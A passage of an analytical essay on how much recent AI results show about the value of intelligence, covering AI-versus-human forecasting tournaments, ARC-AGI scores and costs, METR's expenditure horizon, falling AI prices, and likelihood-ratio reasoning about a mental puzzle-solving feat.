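The latest result is effectively a tie, with a p-value of 0.935. That p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so the true difference could be as large as six points in either direction, which is still much smaller than the gap in early 2025. In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

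AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. On September 5, 2026, a bot won it for the first time, and other bots came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer reported spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot, according to Hindustan Times. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months.

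A third comparison uses superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The institute says its results fit parity better than outperformance. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on later questions.

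Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objects to this comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the 2024 superforecasters rarely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. It also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

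The copying objection is strong. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August and found that none clearly beat the market price it had been given, after allowing for the number of tests. These included the superforecasters and the best AI system, so this part of the benchmark can't show that either has better judgment than the market. The complaint about old human forecasts matters less now, because Metaculus uses current professionals and also finds almost no gap. Good Judgment cited Metaculus as showing professionals winning by a large margin, which was true in 2025 but no longer is.

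The prediction has held so far. No comparison shows AI meaningfully outperforming the best trained people on geopolitical questions, and AI has won only against weaker opponents or on questions that suit computers, such as predicting data series. But the prediction looks much less secure than it did a year ago. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus scores support his view.

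AI's ability to answer harder forecasting questions is still uncertain. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, distinguishes ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, from conditional ones, such as how a particular winner would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, which are more useful for choosing policies. Nobody has had time to test AI on forecasts decades ahead. The usual forecasting methods have also repeatedly failed to predict AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the million-dollar mathematics problems that year.

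### How much room is left above the experts?

A tie between AI and experts could mean that both have reached the limit of what can be predicted, or that AI is passing through the human level on its way up. We can't yet tell which from the scores. If a forecaster says 80% and is right 80% of the time, the remaining error might be pure chance, or someone with a better understanding might have said 95% in most of those cases and 20% in the rest. We can't prove that the error was reducible until a forecaster does better.

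*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses the evidence for a limit on forecasting accuracy. In 2010, Daniel Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% for American football games and 6% for films' box office takings. Large groups of people betting real money improved so little on simple models that perhaps not much further improvement was possible.

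Sport is an unusual test, though, because leagues try to keep it unpredictable. They use salary caps and drafts to make teams more equal, since few people would watch a competition with a predictable winner. The essay compares these markets with Metaculus' professionals. Someone who always forecasts 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. Sports markets improve on that by about 0.04 and the professionals by about 0.13. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would improve by 0.04 if every match had a 70% favourite, and by 0.13 if every question had an 86% favourite. Forecasters can therefore know much more about world events than about football, so a limit estimated from football doesn't carry over to world events.

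The essay then gives guesses of how good AI could get at forecasting. It uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. Each guess assumes that AI's eventual lead over the best people will be as large as some earlier lead. The table's last column shows the average probability that such an AI would have given to events that experts put at 50% and that then happened.

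| AI's lead over the best people equals | AI's highest score | AI's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The lead of prediction markets over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| The lead of the best human team over other superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| A chess computer's lead over a champion | 85 | 62% |

The last estimate treats a chess computer's lead as worth about three pawns. These estimates are analogies, and we can't learn from chess how predictable a war is. The essay also acknowledges that some of its numbers come from rough calculations done with AI's help. Still, it makes the dispute more concrete, because even the most generous guess moves a forecast from 50% to 62%, which is far from certainty. The essay gives a 70% chance that AI will get far beyond top human forecasters.

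An improvement of four percentage points could still be worth a lot, since the trader in the earlier example did well with an advantage of only one point. The price of a forecast may matter more. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Even if the AI forecast is only equally good, a town council that could never have paid $10,000 can now get one for each of its building projects. This is a small-scale example of Smith's copying argument, which works even if forecasting accuracy can't improve any further.

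### Why the economy has changed so little

The economic figures are much less dramatic than the mathematics. Smith says that recent productivity growth is decent but nothing amazing, and that employment has not been greatly disrupted. People still drive to work and sit in front of a computer. There are three main possible explanations for why very capable AI has not transformed the world as quickly as some people expected.

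In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects of AI to take decades, because inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to use them happen at different speeds. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives AI code editors as an example of a product built on language models. Early adoption is individuals making simple apps with these editors, and much more personalised software might come later, once people's habits have changed. He also stresses that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

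Slow adoption could make AI's effect hard to see in economy-wide productivity figures. Suppose 30% of workers use AI for a fifth of their work, and it saves them a quarter of the time on that part. The saving across the economy is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 1.5% of working time. Spread over three years, that adds half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, which is easy to miss among normal fluctuations, even though those workers would notice the difference every day.

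Bottlenecks are another possible explanation, including the governance and other frictions that Ruxandra Teslo blames in a passage Smith quotes. Companies may use AI for everything it can do and still gain little because they are waiting for permits, laboratory results or building work. In Jones's model, even infinitely productive machines would make research only slightly more than twice as fast if people kept all their present tasks.

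The remaining explanation is saturation, in which extra intelligence adds little because people were already doing the tasks about as well as anyone could. The mathematics results and the improvements in software work count against this as a general explanation. It could still be true of many everyday decisions, like Smith's decision about lunch, where it is hard to say what a much better answer would be.

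The productivity figures can't choose between these, because all three predict modest growth for now. They differ in what should happen inside a company:

- If adoption is the problem, companies that have reorganised around AI should already be far ahead of similar ones that haven't, and the rest should catch up over time even if models stop improving.
- With bottlenecks, even those companies gain little. Work piles up in front of the slow steps, and whoever controls those steps can charge more.
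- Saturation predicts that replacing last year's model with a smarter one makes no difference to the quality of the work, in a company that already uses AI heavily and isn't waiting for anything else.

The last of these is fairly easy to test. A company could give the old and new models to different teams at random and have customers or outside experts judge the results. A null result would need careful interpretation, because an unnoticed bottleneck would also produce one.

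Timing further weakens the economic evidence for saturation. The most impressive AI systems are a few months old, and companies take longer than that to change how they work. Many of the most impressive results also have no immediate commercial use. The Navier–Stokes proof greatly extended what machines can do, but on its own it won't help an airline save fuel this year. Slow early growth also doesn't settle whether AI is like earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology.

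Forecasting illustrates how large the adoption gap can be. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that any gain from superhuman forecasts would probably be tiny compared with the gain from getting decision-makers to pay attention to good forecasts. Good forecasts existed before AI could produce them, but most institutions didn't use them.

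## What a puzzle solved the hard way can show

Forecasters answer hundreds of questions, so anyone can compare their scores and work out how much of the difference might be luck. The cube story has one person, one puzzle and one success. The readers of *Returns to intelligence* disagreed about how much that success proves, partly because they were arguing about three claims at once:

- Drake Thomas is very able.
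- People differ widely in ability.
- Ability brings valuable results.

Someone could accept any one of these claims and doubt the next. The post's conclusion is about how widely people differ, though its title suggests a conclusion about results.

### How much one success should change your mind

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim:

LR = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

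To update your opinion, you multiply your prior odds on the claim by this ratio. If you thought the claim was as likely as not, evidence with a ratio of 10 raises the odds to 10 to 1, or about 91%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if it is impressive.

Nobody has measured the real probabilities for the cube, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a very able person has a 1 in 20 chance of solving it mentally and anyone else has a 1 in 100,000 chance. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 5,000 in favour of the solver being very able. Even if only one person in a thousand is that able, the odds that Thomas is one of them go from 999 to 1 against to about 5 to 1 in favour. Nobody places fourteen pieces correctly by guessing, and his friends checked the answer with a printed copy. Unless the real numbers are very strange, we should conclude that he is very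 able, at least at this sort of thing.

It is harder to learn from one story how widely people differ. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 could solve the cube mentally if ability varies widely, and only 1 in 100,000 if it doesn't. If a share p of people can do something, a group of n people has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of including at least one of them. For a group of 1,000, this is 63% if ability varies widely and 1% if it doesn't, so one success favours wide variation by about 63 to 1. The ratio depends heavily on the size of the group.

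| People the story could have come from | Chance of a solver if ability varies widely | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% | about 100 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% | about 63 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% | about 10 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | about 1 |

Among a million people, someone would almost certainly solve the puzzle either way, so you learn nothing from hearing about one who did. This is a selection effect, the distortion that comes from noticing and retelling only the striking cases.

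It isn't obvious which row fits the cube. Only a few friends were in the room, and before he tried the puzzle, Thomas said he could probably solve it. That counts in the story's favour, because nobody had to look through a long list of failures to find him. But if he had given up after an hour, there would have been no post, and any other user of the forum could also have posted about a clever friend. One reader replied with the most impressive anecdote they had heard about a living person, adding that they hadn't particularly sought such stories out. Even so, someone who has heard stories about 10,000 people over the years and retells the best one has, in effect, searched 10,000 people.

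The number of feats matters as well as the number of people. If you know 200 people and would be impressed by any of 50 different feats, there are 10,000 chances for someone you know to impress you. A ratio below 10 therefore seems more reasonable for the cube than 63, though the cube would still be some evidence.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the feat is easier than it looks. Perhaps one person in ten could do it, given three free hours and the willingness to try. A success would then be even less surprising, and could happen even if people didn't differ much in ability. The failures are evidence against this, since the puzzle's designer and his son both had wooden pieces and neither solved it, though nobody recorded how long they spent. Researchers could test this by paying 200 strangers to try the puzzle for three hours each under the same conditions. But the tests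 that armies and schools give to large numbers of people already show that ability varies a great deal, so the cube adds very little evidence on this point.

For the claim that ability brings valuable results, the ratio is 1. Thomas is as likely to solve the cube in a world where clever people transform science and business as in one where they achieve no more than anyone else. A smaller group or a harder puzzle wouldn't change this, because nothing in the story depends on whether ability leads to anything people value.

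### Practice, tricks and spatial skill

The reader who played chess on walks without a board gave other examples of feats that seem less impressive once you know how people do them. The reader's roommate could memorise long random strings within seconds, using memory techniques that anyone can learn. When a famous scientist at dinner mentioned something growing at a certain percentage, the reader immediately gave the doubling time and got a surprised look. The trick is to divide 0.69 (roughly the natural logarithm of 2) by the growth rate, which isn't hard. At 5% a year, the doubling time is about 14 years.

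A trick like this lowers the likelihood ratio for ability. If most people who know it can perform the feat, then performing the feat mainly shows that you know the trick. Another reader brought up a well-known story in which von Neumann solved a puzzle without the trick. Two trains 100 miles apart approach each other at 50 miles an hour, and a fly shuttles between them at 75 miles an hour until they meet. The easy way to find how far the fly travels is to notice that the trains meet after one hour, so the fly covers 75 miles. The hard way is to sum the infinite series of its trips, 60 + 12 + 2.4 + .... Von Neumann supposedly answered at once, and when the questioner assumed he had spotted the trick, he said he had summed the series.

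The impressive part of that story is the laborious method. The reader who mentioned the story thought the right lesson was how good a person should be at geometric series.

No obvious trick would make the cube easy. Practice is a better explanation, because people who often manipulate shapes mentally probably get much better at it. Thomas's confidence suggests that he had done something similar before, but the post doesn't mention how much practice he had, which is a serious gap. The comparison with chess is imperfect, though, because strong chess players recognise positions after seeing thousands like them, and nobody has memorised a large number of positions from a puzzle that one student cut out of wood in the 1970s.

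The objection about spatial skill holds even if Thomas had never practised. Suppose a person who is brilliant at everything and a person who is brilliant only at shapes each have a 1 in 20 chance of solving the cube. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so solving the cube isn't evidence for one description over the other. A different kind of test could distinguish them, such as untangling a legal argument or learning an unfamiliar language.

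Without such a test, the best guess comes from how abilities correlate in other people. If spatial ability correlated at 0.5 with other kinds of reasoning, someone four standard deviations above average in spatial ability would on average be two above in the others. That is still very good, but people at that level are about 700 times as common as people four standard deviations above average. This estimate also fits the reader's impression that Thomas was clearly better than Schmidt-Nielsen at rotating shapes and not obviously smarter in general.

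### Slow, without tools, or not worth doing

The reader who complained about the "most inefficient way possible" could have meant that Thomas was slow, that he refused to use available tools, or that the puzzle wasn't worth solving.

The objection that three hours was slow is the weakest. Someone in the student lounge solved the puzzle within a night, but that could have taken one person ten minutes or five people until dawn. The designer had failed after working on it for some time, and his son had years to try. Three hours may well be faster than most people would manage with the pieces in front of them.

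Thomas used no tools, though a computer program could have done the whole job. Filling the cube is an exact-cover problem, which means choosing from a list of options so that each requirement is met exactly once. Every possible position of every piece is an option, and there are a few thousand in total. The requirements are to fill each of the 64 small spaces once and to use each of the fourteen pieces once.

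The program looks for the requirement with the fewest options left, such as a corner that only three placements can still fill. It tries one of them, crosses out every placement that would overlap it or reuse the same piece, and then repeats the search. If a requirement has no options left, the program undoes its last choice and tries the next one. The method requires no spatial intuition. Because the program never tries the same combination twice, it eventually either finds a solution or proves that there isn't one.

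Taking away the program makes the puzzle a much better test of ability. With the program, Thomas and an average person would both succeed, so success would have a likelihood ratio of about 1. Without the program, the ratio in the earlier illustration was 5,000. Teachers take calculators away during arithmetic tests for the same reason.

The handicap also makes success a poorer sign of usefulness, because hardly any employer forbids tools. A company that packs odd-shaped crates into containers would buy a program to do it, so an employee who could do the packing mentally would save the company only a little electricity. The handicap also changes which ability the test measures. A programmer with an ordinary memory would fail completely without tools, but might write a search program in an hour and never have to solve such a puzzle again.

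The puzzle wasn't worth solving, but that matters only for the claim about valuable results. A wasteful method can produce something valuable. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map by having a computer check well over a thousand cases one after another. Many mathematicians found the method ugly, but it settled a question that had been open for more than a century.

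### Efficiency as part of intelligence

A deeper version of the complaint is that efficiency is part of what intelligence means. Someone who holds this view might say that a laborious solution shows less intelligence than a quick one, even if both are correct.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet gives a formula for his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Leaving out some detail, a system's intelligence is the average, over many tasks, of

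skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task differs from what the system has already practised. Chollet compares skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building roads to new places, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. If one person can solve cubes in their head after ten hours of practice and another needs a thousand, the first is much more intelligent by this definition, though someone watching them would see the same feat.

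This expresses the readers' point about practice as arithmetic by putting practice in the denominator. The three hours Thomas spent thinking don't count against him, because the denominator includes only what he knew and had practised beforehand. If he was new to such puzzles, solving one in that time would be a sign of very efficient learning.

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, which test machines, have also made the cost of thinking a public issue. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. For years, models grew enormously while their scores barely moved. Then, in December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on the first version, about as well as people do, at an estimated cost of $4,500 per puzzle. It had solved the puzzles the hard way, and critics could reasonably ask what use that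 was. A year later, GPT-5.2 did slightly better for about $12 a puzzle, although much of the saving came from making fewer attempts in parallel.

The second version followed the same pattern. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, kept only puzzles that at least two untrained people had solved. The best entry in its 2025 competition scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored over 90% on both versions, at a cost that Alberto calls negligible in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25%.

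Low cost isn't the same as intelligence in Chollet's sense either. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program that uses no neural network and searches for short rules to explain the grids. It solved 13% of the second version's public puzzles for $0.000035 each. But they had given it hints about which kinds of pattern to look for, and those hints count as prior knowledge.

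### A scoring rule that rewards staring into space

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. A level's score depends on how many actions the player takes:

score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.

Here a is the player's number of actions and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If that person needed 10 actions and the machine 100, the machine scores 1%. Only actions that change the game count, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, so thinking does not count against the player.

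Under this rule, the "most inefficient way possible" to solve the cube is the most efficient in terms of moves. If the baseline is 14 moves, one per piece, someone who tries out the wooden pieces by hand and makes 140 moves before completing the cube scores 1%. Thomas, who stares into space for three hours and then writes down 14 correct placements, scores 100%.

Saving moves makes sense when a wrong one is hard to undo. A surgeon, or a chemist with a small sample of a rare compound, should think for three hours to avoid one wrong step. With wooden blocks, a wrong step wastes only a second, so trying things out is usually better.

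OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 and cost less to run when it thought more. It scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). At maximum effort it finished the games in fewer moves, which saved more money than the extra thinking cost.

Those scores come from a standard set-up in which the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. When ARC Prize used software that preserved the model's earlier reasoning between moves, the same model scored 99.9% for about $19,000. It took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In March, no leading model had reached 1%. In December, Faisal reports, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with software that preserved its reasoning and 70.3% without it, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest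 score in the standard set-up, 81.2%.

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In these games the best models already use actions as efficiently as people do, but they cost much more. At $150 an hour, $19,000 would pay someone to play games for about 125 hours.

Practice makes results harder to interpret for machines, as it does for people. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, but it came out after the format of the games had become public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on a private set of puzzle games. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar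 way. You would expect that pattern from a player with a lot of practice at one kind of game, although the test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

Help from people can be an even bigger problem. Researchers at Duke University gave the earlier Opus 4.6 custom software for one game it knew. The model scored 97.1% on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. Its success on the known game had a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of general ability, because the software would have worked whether or not the model could handle anything new.

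### When a laborious method is worth paying for

Games have no natural budget, but research does. In July 2026 METR proposed measuring AI agents by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human would buy the same amount of improvement. If G_agent(x) is the improvement an agent achieves with x dollars and G_human(x) is what people achieve with the same money, the horizon H is where

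G_agent(H) = G_human(H).

Below H the agent is the better choice, and above it people are. The measure assumes that agents start well but run out of ideas sooner than people do. If agents stop running out of ideas, the curves no longer cross and the horizon doesn't exist.

The $3,300 limit METR found in the contest to speed up a small language model's training was Opus 4.8's horizon. It depends heavily on how much it costs people to achieve a 1% gain, which METR put at $2,500 based on two interviews and an AI's reading of past contributions. The horizon would be only $120 if people could achieve that gain for $1,000, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. Whether an agent's method is wasteful or a bargain can therefore depend on who else is available to do the work.

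An agent that beats a person at $1,000 doesn't necessarily beat them at $2,000 by running twice. METR compares the work to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches strips them quickly, and on a second run it finds the same branches bare. In the contest, much of the agents' work was adjusting settings. More money didn't help much because they rarely found the kind of improvements that remained. This limit is the capability frontier, and it makes the cost curve flatten out.

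The human contributors don't look very efficient either. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one tinkered for about 20 hours before any improvement showed signs of working. Their method still gave better returns at large budgets because it kept producing new improvements.

At METR's wage of $150 an hour, three hours of work on the cube costs $450. Running the search program costs almost nothing, though someone has to write it once.

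### Whether a costly first success means more for a machine

An expensive success by a machine is in one way better evidence than an expensive success by a person, because the machine's cost will probably fall quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $4,500 today would cost about $350 next year and $27 the year after. They found that the price of scoring 75% on a test of graduate-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

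The price of reaching a score falls fastest just after a machine first reaches it, when the success looks most wasteful. The price initially falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, the decline has slowed to 32% a quarter, or nearly fivefold a year.

With practice, Thomas might solve the next cube in an hour, but he won't do it for a fraction of a cent in 2028, and nobody can copy him. A machine's success, unlike his, is also evidence about what anybody with a computer may soon be able to do.

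Machines are also easier to retest. If a model solves one cube, its developer can give it a thousand new ones that evening and count the failures, which removes most of the selection effect. But developers don't always publish the failures. METR says reports of AI contributions to difficult optimisation problems are biased towards successes, which makes it hard to judge how often such contributions happen.

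The fall in prices may be less impressive than it looks, for several reasons. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up, so part of the early drop may come from shrinking profit margins. One of their readers pointed out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, which keeps prices below cost. Another argued that the price of finished work also includes failed attempts, checking and a person's approval, and probably falls much more slowly than the price of a test answer. The rate also varies between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only about threefold on another.

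Reaching a new score keeps getting more expensive, while matching it later gets cheaper. The cost of training leading language models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

If recent progress had come mainly from spending more on each attempt, the record of successes would be a poor guide to what is practical. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked this by counting only successes that cost less than a set share of what a person would charge. Even under the strictest limit, the length of task that AI could handle still doubled about every three months. AI may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make these results look better than they should, but they suggest that most of the progress didn't depend on very expensive attempts.

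Even so, a low price can't make a worthless result valuable. Nobody needs wooden cubes solved, so a machine that solved them for a hundredth of a cent still wouldn't be useful.

### What would count as evidence of high returns

Evidence about valuable results has to come from a field that produces them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests what to look for in biology. He thinks a handful of tools and techniques, such as gene editing, are responsible for over half of the field's progress, and he gives three reasons for believing that more intelligence would greatly speed up the discovery of such tools.

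A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. This would be very unlikely if every researcher had the same chance. If 10,000 biologists were equally likely to make each of 20 discoveries, the chance that any of them would make two or more would be only about 2%. Repeat winners are therefore good evidence that some researchers have an advantage, but the advantage needn't be intelligence. A first discovery brings money, equipment and the best students, all of which help with a second. Researchers who made a second discovery after moving to a small, poorly funded laboratory would be stronger evidence that the advantage is intelligence.

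Amodei also points out that many discoveries could have come years earlier. His example is CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. He says scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. If everything else needed for a discovery was already available, only the idea was missing, and smarter researchers would have had it sooner.

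The history of CRISPR supports this less well than it seems to. Researchers noticed the repeated sequences in 1987 but had no idea what they were for. In 2005 several groups found that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. They could see this only because databases of viral DNA had grown. The gene-editing tool followed in 2012. For much of those 25 years, the field was short of data. The seven years from 2005 to 2012 are a fairer measure of the delay, and researchers spent some of that time on necessary experiments.

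Amodei's other kind of delay is lack of support, as with the inventor of mRNA vaccines. That example seems to support the opposite conclusion, because the inventor was clever enough and had the idea, but other scientists and funders failed to recognise it. The commenter who said that the hard part is telling able people apart from fake experts could have cited this case. More intelligence among the funders might have helped.

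The third sign is that successful projects are often small, improvised or afterthoughts, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money. The selection effect from the cube applies here too, because people tell stories about the cheap side project that changed biology, not the thousands that failed. If 1,000 small projects produced five major discoveries in total and 10 large ones produced another five, half of the discoveries would come from small projects, even though a large project would be 100 times as likely to succeed. It is more useful to compare discoveries per dollar, which requires a list of the failures.

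Each of these signs still has a likelihood ratio above 1, because it would be more common in a field where thinking is the scarce input than in one where it isn't. Somebody could also check for these signs in other fields. Particle physics would probably show few of them. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012, after thousands of people had built and run a 27-kilometre collider. A smarter theorist in 1970 could have done very little to bring the discovery forward.
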